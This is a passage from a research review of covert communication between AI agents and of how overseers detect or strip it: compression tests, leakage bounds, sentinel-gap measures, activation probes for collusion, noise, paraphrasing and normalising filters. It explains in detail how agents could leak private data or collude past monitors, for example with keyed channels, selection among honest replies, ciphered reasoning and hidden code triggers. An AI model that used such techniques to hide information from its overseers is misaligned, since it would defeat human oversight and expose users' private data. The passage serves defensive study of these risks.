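The sensor from earlier shows how the test weakens. Suppose it emits 1,000 symbols and a sender overwrites 100 of them with encrypted bits. The overseer compresses the result with a code that is ideal for the honest sensor, and sets the alarm so that 1% of honest messages trigger it. With a 90/10 sensor, an honest symbol takes 0.469 bits on average. An encrypted one takes (0.152 + 3.322)/2 = 1.737 bits on average, because half of the encrypted symbols are 0s, which are rare in honest messages and take 3.322 bits each. The 100 encrypted symbols add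 about 127 bits to the compressed message on average. The table compares this with sensors whose symbols are closer to fair coin flips.

| Honest symbols | Honest compressed length | Typical variation (standard deviation) | Added by the payload | Payloads caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 469 bits | 30 bits | 127 bits | 96% |
| 60/40 | 971 bits | 9 bits | 6 bits | 5% |
| 50/50 | 1,000 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1% |

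The payload is the same size in every row. In the last row, the overseer flags messages that carry the payload no more often than it flags honest ones. The original message had 1,000 bits of entropy, the maximum for its length. After the sender overwrites 100 bits with the payload, 900 bits of the original remain, and the total is still 1,000.

Well-compressed messages are close to the last row. An overseer who tests the 90/10 sensor's readings before compression has a good chance of catching the payload, but if the sender overwrites part of the compressed string, the string's length doesn't change. Normalized compression distance doesn't help either. Two honest compressed messages usually share nothing that a compressor can find, so their distance is about 1, about the same as the distance between an honest message and an encrypted payload.

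An overseer that has the decoder should decompress each message before testing its contents. This will expose a payload that the sender wrote clumsily into the readings, but not one whose encrypted bits decode to plausible readings.

A better detector needs statistical structure in honest messages to model. For images, Barni and colleagues describe large improvements between 2011 and 2018, first from detectors that combined many small statistical models and then from neural networks trained on images with and without payloads. Those detectors exploit complicated dependencies between neighbouring pixels. The bits of an ideally compressed message have no such dependencies, so more training data and larger networks would not help a detector that sees only the bits.

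### Two limits on proving that a message is incompressible

Proving that a message is as dense as it looks would rule out any hidden pattern, but two mathematical results about Kolmogorov complexity limit an overseer's ability to do this. Unlike entropy, which describes a distribution, Kolmogorov complexity describes a single string. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can print it.

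No program can compute K for every string. Suppose somebody wrote one that was 10,000 bits long. With perhaps 1,000 more bits of code, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose K exceeded a million bits. That 11,000-bit program would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

An overseer can find upper bounds on a string's Kolmogorov complexity, K, because any short description that reproduces the string proves that it is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the string is incompressible. For example, a secure pseudorandom generator can expand a 128-bit key into a million bits whose complexity is at most a few thousand bits, yet no feasible compressor will shorten them.

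The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved the second result. He showed that for any consistent set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check, there is a number L such that nobody can use those axioms to prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. The argument is similar. If such a proof existed, a program could search all possible proofs in order until it found one, then print the string. If the program were shorter than L bits, it would have printed a string that no program that short can print. L is roughly the length of such a program, which may be only a few thousand bits.

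Almost all strings are incompressible because there are far fewer short programs than longer strings. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. An overseer who flips a coin a million times can therefore be almost certain that the result is incompressible, but can never prove it from the string alone.

These limits matter less in practice than they sound, because overseers routinely act on strong evidence without a proof, and a good estimate of a message's density would be enough for most purposes. But even a proof of density would not show whether the message hides a payload.

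### An incompressible message can still carry a payload

Even if an overseer could prove that a 469-bit message was incompressible, the proof would not show whether the message was an encrypted payload, compressed sensor readings or coin flips. A payload encrypted with a one-time pad is almost certain to be incompressible too.

No test of a message's bits alone can expose a payload. For any 469-bit message and any 469-bit payload, exactly one key turns the message into the payload, so in that sense every message contains every possible payload of its length. Whether a message carries one depends on how the sender chose the bits and what the receiver can do with them, and neither is a property of the bits themselves.

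A highly compressible message can also carry a payload. Two agents could agree that a report of 1,000 zeros means "start now". The report would compress to almost nothing and no test for encrypted data would flag it, so the overseer would have no reason to object unless zeros were the wrong answer.

A more useful test measures how much of a message remains unexplained once the overseer knows the facts behind it. If the overseer has the sensor's readings and the encoder is fixed, zero bits remain unexplained. If the overseer accepts only messages it can specify with at most ten more bits, the sender's choice of message can carry only about ten hidden bits. This avoids the mathematical limits because the overseer only has to find a short description, not prove that none exists. However, the overseer needs information beyond the message itself.

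### Traits that pass through filtered data

Even a thorough search for suspicious content can miss information that nobody put there on purpose. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one language model (the teacher) a trait and had it generate data unrelated to that trait. They filtered the data and used it to fine-tune, or further train, a second model (the student).

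In one experiment, the teacher's instructions described a love of owls, and the teacher then wrote sequences of numbers. The filter allowed only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. After training on 10,000 examples, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without such instructions showed no comparable change.

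Harmful traits also passed to the student despite filtering. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in other ways. They removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the filter kept only correct and harmless-looking ones, the figure was about 8%.

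Neither people who inspected the most common outputs nor a language model acting as a judge could reliably find any reference to the traits. The filters checked format and meaning, which showed no sign of them. The data must still have differed statistically from an ordinary teacher's, or students trained on the two would have turned out alike. An overseer with a copy of the original model might be able to measure that difference over thousands of examples.

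The trait fits the definition of a payload, since it is information beyond what the data was for, but it is not a deliberate message, because the teacher did not encode anything. Cloud and colleagues prove that if a teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher takes a small training step, a student that imitates the teacher on any data will tend to move in the same direction. In a small demonstration, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating its teacher's outputs on random images, even though those outputs were unrelated to digits, as long as both networks started from the same parameters.

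That starting point acts somewhat like a shared key. The traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same parameters, but did not pass reliably between models with different starting parameters. Some open-weight models picked up preferences for certain animals and not others, for unknown reasons.

The student also has to be trained on the data. When Cloud and colleagues put the same examples in a model's prompt instead, its preferences did not change, so the study is not evidence that agents influence each other in this way when they exchange messages during a task. The training also shifts the student's behaviour rather than sending a particular set of ten bits that a receiver can read. Cloud and colleagues do warn that someone could use the effect to plant traits on purpose.

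The risk for an overseer comes later, if a company trains new models on its agents' saved messages. Removing every suspicious message first would not be enough. Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations also examine where models and their training data came from.

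## What can messages alone tell an overseer, and what does more access add?

Tests on message bits are weak partly because overseers rarely know what honest traffic looks like. But even if an overseer knew the exact probability of every honest message and could confirm that the agents' real messages followed the same probabilities, that wouldn't show that the messages carried no payload. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, work out how much would remain uncertain.

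The motivating case is a personal assistant that runs on someone's device, can read private emails and health records, and hands routine jobs to an agent in the cloud. An overseer reads every message that leaves the device. If someone had tampered with the assistant, it could let a sensitive fact, such as whether a record contains a certain diagnosis, influence which of several ordinary messages it sent. The cloud agent would still do its job, and the overall mix of messages could stay the same.

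### An overseer with perfect statistics

Pandey and colleagues assume the overseer knows how often each private state occurs, how an honest sender would respond to each one, how the receiver reacts to each message and which attacks to suspect. The overseer also knows the exact distribution of the messages actually sent, so small samples are never the problem. It lacks only a trusted record of which private state lay behind each message. This gap is realistic, because telling the overseer what was in the health record would itself disclose it, and network logs don't show which file a reply drew on.

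Leakage here is the mutual information between the message and the private state, the number of bits by which reading a message reduces uncertainty about that state. The overseer knows how often each state and each message occurs, but not which states go with which messages. Each pairing that fits these frequencies is a coupling, with the private state in place of the payload. The leakage can therefore be any value from zero to the maximum, which a minimum-entropy coupling attains.

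For example, suppose the private state is a fair bit and honest agents send one of two messages, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The leakage can be anything from 0 to 0.459 bits. Seeing more messages of the same kind doesn't narrow this range, because the overseer already knows the distribution exactly.

An overseer also can't get the limit for several messages by adding up the limits for each. Over two independent rounds of the same example, the sum is 0.918 bits. The true maximum is 1.099 bits if the sender learns the private bits one at a time, and 1.394 bits if it knows both before sending anything.

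In this model, an overseer who sees the messages and knows how the receiver responds to each one learns nothing more about the private state by watching the receiver's actions, because those actions depend only on the message and chance.

### Four bits or five

An overseer may also know what each message should be about. To show that this can still be insufficient, Pandey and colleagues construct two senders that handle incident reports. Each report belongs to one of 16 equally likely routes, and the sender has to tell the receiver which one. The report also contains a private bit that the receiver doesn't need, equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the route. The message format has room for the route and one extra bit.

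| | Honest sender | Leaking sender |
|---|---|---|
| Route in the message | True route | True route |
| Extra bit in the message | Coin flip | Private bit |
| How often the extra bit is 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Incidents routed correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Information disclosed about the report | 4 bits | 5 bits |

An overseer who had every message, every action by the receiver and the true route of every incident would see exactly the same distribution whether or not the sender was leaking. The leaking sender needs no secret key. Anyone can read the extra bit, including the overseer, but the overseer has nothing to compare it with.

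### When the interval closes

An overseer who knows only the overall distribution of messages can determine the leakage with certainty in just two cases, neither of much practical use to agents performing tasks: there is only one possible private state, or the sender always sends the same message.

An overseer can bound the total leakage more tightly if it knows how messages depend on the task state, the part of the private state that the task needs (the route, in the example). The leakage is then at least what the messages disclose about the task state, and at most that amount plus the most they could disclose about the rest of the private state, averaged over the possible task states. Pandey and colleagues prove that this added amount is zero if and only if every task state determines either the rest of the private state or the honest message. For the incident reports, the leakage is between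 4 and 5 bits, and removing the extra bit from the format would make it exactly 4.

The condition applies directly to compressed messages. In the sensor example, the task state is the 1,000 readings. If the format allows only one string for each sequence of readings, the readings determine the message, and both ends of the interval are about 469 bits, all of them about the readings. If honest encoders make 50 free two-way choices by coin flip, the interval runs from about 469 to 519 bits, assuming the sender has at least 50 random-looking bits of other private data to leak. In both cases, the overseer needs trustworthy readings to confirm that the messages match them.

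Free text rarely meets the condition, because an honest language model will phrase the same fact in different ways. The interval may be wider than necessary for a particular agent, since the proofs allow a sender to respond to its private state in any way, and a real model may be less flexible. But to claim a narrower interval, an overseer needs evidence of what that agent can't do, and the messages don't provide it.

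An overseer should also test whole transcripts rather than each position in them. Two message bits can each be 1 50% of the time and look honest separately, yet always match, which anyone comparing them would soon notice. Agents remember earlier messages, so checking one round at a time could miss a lot.

### A test with a small language model

The theory covers senders that match honest messages exactly, but a real sender might fail to do so. Pandey and colleagues therefore tested several monitors on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They wrote 64 artificial incident records covering 16 routes. The model had to state the fault's domain and severity and add a short summary, without disclosing the administrative fields. One bit of those fields served as the private bit.

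One sender leaked this bit by choosing which of its own ordinary replies to send. A receiver who knew the rule recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.60%, against 98.90% for the honest sender, a difference small enough to be chance, so an overseer who checked only routing accuracy would have had no reason for concern. A second sender also used ordinary replies but kept the distribution of messages for each route almost identical to the honest sender's. Its receiver recovered the bit in 97.7% of rounds.

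| What the monitor used | Messages per score | AUC, first sender | AUC, distribution-preserving sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the text | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How predictable the honest model found the text | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The sender's selection rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The sender's selection rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The receiver's rule and the true private bit | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

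The generic monitors did no better than chance, even on the sender that changed the distribution. The monitor given the selection rule did much better when it combined 16 messages. It reached an AUC of 0.972, but at the alarm threshold the researchers had set in advance, it detected only 56% of the leaking groups, with a false alarm rate of 1.6%. There were only 64 groups of each kind, so these rates are rough, and the AUC of 0.540 for the distribution-preserving sender is within the range of chance.

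The informed monitor knew all 64 possible records and could calculate how likely the honest model was to write each message for each record. An overseer of real agents would have to estimate these probabilities for files that nobody had listed. Telling the monitors the true route made no difference, because almost every message already stated it.

Pandey and colleagues predicted the informed monitor's limit from honest messages alone. A sender that only chooses among honest replies shifts the distribution of messages because some replies fit one value of the private bit better than the other. When the bit is fair and an ordinary reply has an even chance of conveying the right value, the shift is proportional to how much honest messages already depend on the bit. They estimated a total variation distance of 0.189, which implies a maximum AUC of 0.671 on a single message. The monitor reached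 0.645.

Training agents to be discreet can therefore make this sender harder to detect. If honest messages depend half as strongly on the private bit, a monitor needs about four times as many messages to detect the sender. If they don't depend on it at all, no test of the messages and routes can detect it. The small model stated at least one administrative value in 18.8% of its honest messages, despite the instruction not to. A model that followed this instruction more closely would have given the informed monitor less evidence.

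The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, so its scores shouldn't be generalized to other agents. The proofs don't depend on the experiment. *Undetectable conversations between AI agents via pseudorandom noise-resilient key exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) proves under cryptographic assumptions that auditing transcripts can't rule out covert coordination, even if the auditor knows the agents' private contexts.

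### A trusted record of what the sender knew

The bottom row of the monitor table shows how much the missing record would help an overseer. For the two incident senders, an overseer who learns the true private bit can compare it with the extra bit in the message. The two bits always match if the sender is leaking, but only half the time if it is honest. If both senders are equally likely beforehand, one comparison lets the overseer identify the sender correctly 75% of the time. An honest sender's bits have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching in all of ten comparisons.

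With a full and sufficiently large record of private states and messages, an overseer can determine the exact mutual information between them instead of an interval. A company that runs its own agents may be able to keep such a record by logging everything an agent read before sending each message. The log has to come from software that the agent can't alter, and someone has to be allowed to read it, which is a real obstacle if the agent reads medical files.

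An overseer must also know which part of the record to compare. The incident report had one private bit, but an agent's context can run to hundreds of pages, and a payload might depend on any combination of facts in them. Estimating the mutual information between long texts and long messages takes far more data than comparing two bits. An overseer can determine it exactly only if they already know the exact joint distribution.

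A sender and receiver who share a key can hide content even from an overseer with a perfect record. If the key consists of fresh random bits that the overseer doesn't have, the messages can reveal a private bit to the receiver while remaining statistically independent of it for the overseer. Pandey and colleagues prove that no audit of the private states, messages and actions detects this in the balanced case. They find that a canonical interface, which forces each message into a fixed form, still limits what such a pair can exchange.

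### An original to compare with

When an agent passes on existing content, the overseer may be able to keep the original. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang, workshops at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) studies agents that exchange images. Agents built on the same image model share an internal description of each picture, and small changes to that description can carry data without visibly altering the picture.

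*When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* compares seven detectors with four levels of access, on three sets of images and three versions of the image model. With the same payload, monitors that saw only the pixels reached an AUC of 0.61, while monitors that could compare an image with a reference reached 1.00. In their slides, Ge-Wang and colleagues conclude that a safety claim about such agents has to specify what the monitor could access. They also recommend reporting detection rates at a stated rate of false alarms instead of AUC. Pandey and colleagues' results are a good reason to do so, because an AUC of 0.972 came with a detection rate of 56%.

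Having the original image makes detection easier because the overseer no longer has to judge whether an image is typical of honest ones. Any unexplained difference from the original is suspicious, however natural the image looks, and a secret key can't remove that difference. The same applies to a compressed file if the overseer has the uncompressed data and the encoder can produce only one output from that data.

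To check a message against its original, the overseer must trust the original and know which differences are legitimate, such as those caused by resizing. The check also misses a payload that the sender hides in the choice of which picture to pass on or which file to quote, because every option matches its original perfectly. Most agent messages have no original, because the agent composes them.

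### Does the message help one receiver more than another?

When there is no original to compare a message with, an overseer could examine the message's effects. Anwar and colleagues reason that agents exchange hidden content for a purpose, so it should help a receiver who can decode it do something better than an otherwise similar agent, called a sentinel, who can't. The overseer gives both agents the same task, with and without the message, and compares how much the message improves each agent's performance.

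Let U be the best average score an agent can achieve on the task. The usable information in a message is the score with the message minus the score without it:

I = U(with message) − U(without message).

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of

1 − I(sentinel)/I(receiver).

Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gap between their gains is 30 percentage points. Dividing this by the receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means that the sentinel misses three quarters of the message's usefulness to the receiver.

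These formulas don't use a cover distribution, so the method avoids the circular problem of finding honest samples. Anwar and colleagues add that it can detect hidden content even if the messages match honest ones perfectly. This doesn't contradict the proof that watching the receiver adds nothing, because here the overseer sets the receiver a question and already knows the answer. If the question is "what was the private bit?", the overseer needs a trusted record of that bit to mark the answers. The measure therefore relies on the same missing pairing, though only for the facts in the question.

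Testing the receiver could also expose a keyed sender that escapes an audit of private states and messages. A receiver that shares the sender's key would identify the private bit more often than a sentinel without the key. The test works only if the receiver does its best.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models reading written reasoning. They created the hidden content themselves because current models showed only early signs of being able to do so. In the simplest test, the sentinel read text with a growing share of its words in a basic cipher, while the receiver read plain text. When both were copies of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with all of them in cipher.

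In another test, models learned to track a coin through a series of flips while writing codewords for heads and tails. One model had four codewords, and reading its own text improved its accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalised gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had learned the task without codewords. A sentinel that had learned two of the four codewords gained 37 points, which cut the gap to 0.29. Giving a sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, and the sentinel worked out the codewords more often.

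In a more realistic experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while solving programming problems and planting a secret trigger in the code, then tested whether a reader could recover the trigger. The gap grew as they increased the training from 2,000 to 6,000 examples. It was larger for sentinels based on GPT-5 than for those based on GPT-4.1, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model, perhaps because a cipher is easier to read for models from the same family as the one that wrote it.

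The gap therefore depends on the choice of sentinel. If the sentinel is too weak, its poor reading can look like evidence of hidden content. A weak sentinel can also make the gap negative, as sometimes happened when a small sentinel gained more from plain text than the receiver did because it had done worse without help. With compressed messages, the overseer has to give the sentinel the decompressor. Otherwise, every message without hidden content will also produce a large gap, because the sentinel can't decompress it. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with capable ones.

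The choice of question matters just as much. When the researchers put the words of a mathematical argument in cipher but left the numbers alone, the gap was close to zero for predicting the answer. On the same kind of text, the gap was large for detecting remarks by the model that it thought it was being evaluated. An overseer who asks the wrong question will therefore miss the hidden content. The researchers propose using a set of questions based on known threats, and hope that later versions won't need a question.

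The measure misses content that anyone can decode. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided them from its own summaries. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh applicant was accepted, and the researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality. The model learned to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants. An untrained sentinel predicted the loan decisions as accurately as the trained model (88%), so there was no positive gap, even though the tone carried information that a fair summary wouldn't have contained. The leaking incident sender could also go undetected if the sentinel could decode the extra bit.

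Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using the measure. The overseer must be able to intercept a message and replay it to different agents. The overseer must also be able to score their responses safely, without letting them act in the world. And the hidden content must affect behaviour before the test ends, so an instruction to do something next month could go unnoticed. A receiver that knows about the test may also underperform on purpose to close the gap with the sentinel. However, it would have to guess how well the sentinel will do, and the overseer can keep the sentinel's identity secret.

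All the experiments examined the reasoning a model writes for itself. The three conditions are easier to satisfy there than for messages in a working team, because the receiver may have changed files, learned new facts or agreed on a convention since the message arrived. The overseer would need to restore the receiver to its earlier state before each trial.

### Reading the agents' internal states

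An overseer who runs the agents can examine their activations, the numbers a model computes internally, while they write. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to recognise a property such as dishonesty. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores to detect collusion.

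The probes were trained on simulated committees in which some members had instructions to steer the decision secretly. They were then tested, without further training, on blackjack games in which colluding players passed information about the cards through public signals. Language models that read the transcripts could separate the colluding games from honest ones only if they had seen examples of the kind of signalling involved. When given examples of the probes' training data instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games. The best method of combining probe scores reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open-weight models.

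No single method was best across all tasks, however, and an overseer can't tell which will work best without already knowing the answers. The probes also transferred only partly to settings where collusion had developed without instructions. In one of these settings, the agents expressed their coordination in words in two of 229 collusive episodes, so the transcript would also have been of little use.

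Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, suspected that collusion probes detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. In earlier tests, every colluder had received the instruction and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. The published type of probe couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46). Their version of another published detector, meant to detect abnormal internal states, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

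They then trained a better probe with refusers among the honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. The timing of a test can mislead too. A rule that looked only for votes in favour of the colluders' option reached an AUC of 0.990 after a committee had voted, but it detected nothing before the vote.

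Activations contained evidence that the public messages lacked. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best detector based on public positions caught 5% of attempts with 1% false alarms. An activation probe trained only on agents that had all received the same instruction, and had chosen freely whether to follow it, caught 45%. Mohsin and Rahman also trained the goal into agents' weights and gave no instruction. Probes still identified those agents with an AUC of 0.995, although the probes may have partly detected traces of the training itself.

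A probe that detects secret instructions is useful to an overseer who can't read the agents' prompts, but it is a poor substitute for a test of payloads. It scores how closely an agent resembles known colluders, and doesn't show which message carried hidden information or how many bits. It may miss payloads that arise by accident in training, since these need not involve anything like a decision to collude. The overseer also needs the activations of every suspected agent, which in practice means running the models.

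### Comparing agents that belong to different owners

Agents from competing companies may meet in a marketplace where nobody can inspect everyone's models or prompts. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this setting that uses only messages, tool calls and timing. Its example is a group of supplier agents that secretly take turns winning contracts. Each bid looks reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many bids by many agents.

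The detector combines several statistics. One estimates the mutual information between what agents write and what happens afterwards, such as who wins. Another tests whether the real assignment of agents to outcomes stands out from those produced by shuffling the agents' identities many times. The rest measure how unusual the wording, timing and tool use are. The overseer sets the alarm threshold so that a chosen share, such as 1%, of groups known to be honest would trigger the alarm.

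Ghanem has not yet measured how well this works, and the performance figures in the paper are placeholders. He does give an upper limit on the detection rate of any detector with the same view. If the relative entropy between honest and colluding records is ε nats and the false alarm rate is α, the detection rate is at most α + √(ε/2). With ε = 0.005 and a 1% false alarm rate, no such detector can catch more than 6% of colluding groups.

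If the overseer sees only a quarter of the messages, and the evidence is spread evenly across all the messages, the ceiling falls to 3.5%. Pooling a hundred independent records of the same kind raises ε to 0.5 and the ceiling to 51%, though a real detector may not come near it.

The shuffling test also assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. Real suppliers aren't, because a firm with lower costs will win more often without colluding. Agents built on the same model might also behave alike without colluding. To set the threshold, the overseer needs honest groups with the same mixture of firms and models. If some of the groups it uses are colluding, the detector will classify collusion as normal.

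Ghanem expects the hardest cases to be agents that communicate by choosing among true statements, because little in their wording is unusual. He also warns that detectors that examine one session at a time will miss payloads spread over many sessions. He suggests keeping a summary of each agent's behaviour under a stable identifier and testing the sessions together. This requires competing owners to agree on identifiers that an agent can't discard between sessions.

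## Can an intermediary remove hidden content it cannot detect?

An active overseer can alter every message in transit so that a hidden payload no longer arrives intact, even if the overseer can't detect it. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn describe postal censors who deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random in case they carried a secret. The censors didn't know which letters had payloads, so they also deleted text from letters that had none.

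Anderson and Petitcolas describe when an overseer can remove undetected hidden content without harming honest messages. The overseer needs a model of the traffic as good as the senders' own, and the information a message has to deliver must be separable from choices that make no difference. The overseer can then replace those choices with random ones. In their example, a software author marks a program by swapping pieces of code for equivalent ones, and a pirate tries to erase the mark by making swaps of his own. He can erase it if he knows every equivalence the author used, but part of the mark may remain if he has missed one.

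### Adding noise

An intermediary can add noise to messages that tolerate small errors. Anderson and Petitcolas randomly deleted a few samples from sound recordings and duplicated about as many others. In classical music, they could do this to one sample in 500 without anyone in their laboratory hearing a difference. The changes still disrupted typical schemes for marking recordings, because someone reading the mark could no longer locate the samples that held it.

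*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk et al., 2003) proposes degrading messages to their minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that users still accept but that destroys covert communication. Human perception sets this level for pictures and sound, while the receiving model's performance would set it for the vectors that some agents exchange. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 8 would remove three quarters of a vector's raw capacity, and an overseer could measure whether the receiver still performed as well.

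An intermediary may be unable to remove all hidden content without ruining the message that carries it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a company's filter for everything an agent sends out. The filter rounds each colour value in an image to one of 64 levels instead of 256, which destroys data hidden in the two lowest bits. But a sender can also hide data in the average brightness of each picture in a series, and the filter can only limit that channel, because removing it would ruin the pictures.

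A key shared by the agents makes noise less effective. Suppose the agents hide each bit in whether a block of k bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, and use the key to choose which bits form a block. Anderson and Petitcolas calculate that an overseer who alters one bit in k at random leaves about 37% of the blocks untouched. Another 20% receive an even number of changes, which cancel out. The receiver therefore reads 57% of the hidden bits correctly, compared with 50% by guessing, and each block still carries about 0.013 bits of hidden information. The noise has removed almost 99% of the capacity, but with enough error correction the agents could still send 100 bits over about 7,500 blocks. Hopper and colleagues also prove that a hidden message can survive limited tampering.

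Agents without a key are much more vulnerable, as the coin-flip channel showed. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, find that the number of errors needed to derail such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the message's length. Spreading a payload over a longer message therefore makes it more fragile, because the overseer has to damage a smaller share of the bits. If 100 errors were enough for 10,000 bits (1%), about 1,000 would be enough for a million (0.1%).

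Compressed messages don't tolerate noise. In the 469-bit sensor code, each string stands for a different sequence of readings, so flipping a single bit changes the readings. The receiver may not notice, because almost every string decodes to something plausible. An overseer who flipped 1% of the bits at random would leave fewer than one honest message in 100 intact. Honest agents could add error correction, but it would also protect any payload in the compressed content.

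### Paraphrasing

Ordinary text leaves more room for rewording than well-compressed messages do, and a language model can paraphrase it. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2023), in *A Perfect Collusion Benchmark*, suggested paraphrasing agents' messages as a pre-emptive defence against collusion. The early evidence was mixed. Dimgba and Williams (2026), reviewing it in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, cite a 2023 study by Roger and Greenblatt in which paraphrasing substantially restricted hidden communication. Mathew and colleagues later trained models to communicate under oversight and paraphrasing, and found that these defences did not consistently prevent hidden communication. Watermarks, the statistical marks that some systems put in generated text, can also survive paraphrasing if there is enough text.

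Paraphrasing may fail to remove hidden content. Suppose a paraphraser keeps the sender's choice between two synonyms 60% of the time and reverses it 40% of the time. Each choice still conveys 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits, so 1,000 choices can carry about 29 bits. Paraphrasing removes this information completely only if the output doesn't depend on which synonym the paraphraser received. That isn't guaranteed when a language model reads the original wording before rewriting it.

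Dimgba and Williams tested rewriting on replies from two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In 104 of the replies, they encoded a payload in the choice of synonyms and checked that a receiver could read it. They then rewrote every reply deterministically, which prevented the receiver from recovering the full payload in 103 of the 104 cases.

Rewriting only the replies flagged by a detector set to a false-alarm rate of about 1% prevented full recovery of the payload in just one case. The rewriting method was the same, but the detector missed nearly all the payloads. A more sensitive detector gave better protection, but the system then altered 35 of 104 clean replies. An overseer who rewrites only suspicious messages therefore still has all the detection problems that rewriting was meant to avoid.

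Dimgba and Williams also tried a rewriter that made random choices. Over four rounds with 48 replies, this rewriter had no lasting advantage over the deterministic one against senders that could switch to another hiding method. Switching let the senders get more bits through, though the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

These counts don't measure how many bits were removed, since a receiver that fails to recover a whole payload may still have recovered most of it, as Dimgba and Williams point out. They also warn that a rewrite can score high for similar meaning and still lose a fact or instruction. For an agent that needs an exact file path or threshold, one changed detail could matter more than a slightly awkward sentence.

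Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to narrow the steganographic gap between receiver and sentinel while preserving the receiver's performance. This is a sensible target, but like the gap itself, it depends on the choice of sentinel and test question.

Paraphrasing is harder still when agents use shorthand. A model can't put "mouthless action-change" into other words without knowing what the agents mean by it. It can either copy the phrase, which lets any private meaning through, or guess, which may corrupt a legitimate instruction.

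### Decompressing, normalising and recompressing

To remove hidden content from compressed traffic, an intermediary has to decompress each message, remove the free choices and compress the result again. In the sensor example, it would decode the 519-bit message and re-encode the readings with each of the 50 free choices set to a fixed value. The receiver would get the same readings, and the 50 hidden bits would be gone.

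The same approach works for DEFLATE, the compression method used in ZIP files. If the intermediary recompresses every file with the same program and settings and discards optional header fields, the result depends only on the file's contents. Any digital signature must then cover the contents rather than the compressed bytes, or recompression will invalidate it.

Decompressing a message may reveal another format that also leaves the sender free choices. An agent's message might be compressed JSON, a common text format for labelled data, with English sentences inside. If the order of ten labels makes no difference, the sender can arrange them in 3,628,800 ways and convey almost 22 bits. The intermediary can remove those bits by sorting the labels, but it has to know that the order is irrelevant. If it reaches something it can't parse, such as an encrypted file, it must either block the message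 or let through as many bits as the file can hold.

Metere's filter handles text in stages, each treating a wider range of messages as equivalent than the one before. The first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets and sorts JSON labels. The second standardizes spacing and repeated punctuation. The third replaces synonyms, contractions and passive constructions with standard forms. In the last, a language model rephrases the whole message. The first stage is lossless in that it removes only things with no legitimate use, but the later stages can lose something that mattered.

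Metere tested the filter against 15 working methods of hiding data in text, images and sound. The measured capacity fell to zero for every channel the filter could destroy. That is good evidence about those 15 methods, but it doesn't set a limit on the capacity of others. The design also has a gap, because messages skip the rephrasing stage and still go out if the rephrasing model is unavailable. An overseer who relied on rephrasing would have to hold those messages back.

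Fisk and colleagues also preferred to normalise structured data. Noise can break an internet packet, but the protocol's specification defines what each field means, so a firewall can work out which variations matter. They built software to hide data in network protocols and a firewall to stop it, and concluded that such a firewall can completely eliminate certain channels. Their Los Alamos National Laboratory page describes the aim as blocking "extraneous or ambiguous information" while preserving the open communication.

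The rules in *IP Normalizations* clear fields that the receiver can do without and cut off any bytes beyond a packet's declared length. One optional rule encrypts the packet's identification number, since the receiver needs it only to match fragments of the same packet. This hides the number the sender chose, but if the firewall used one key throughout, equal numbers would remain equal and a pattern of repeats could still carry information. Normalising even a short, well-documented header takes care, and agents' private formats are rarely so well documented.

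### Randomising a choice without reading the message

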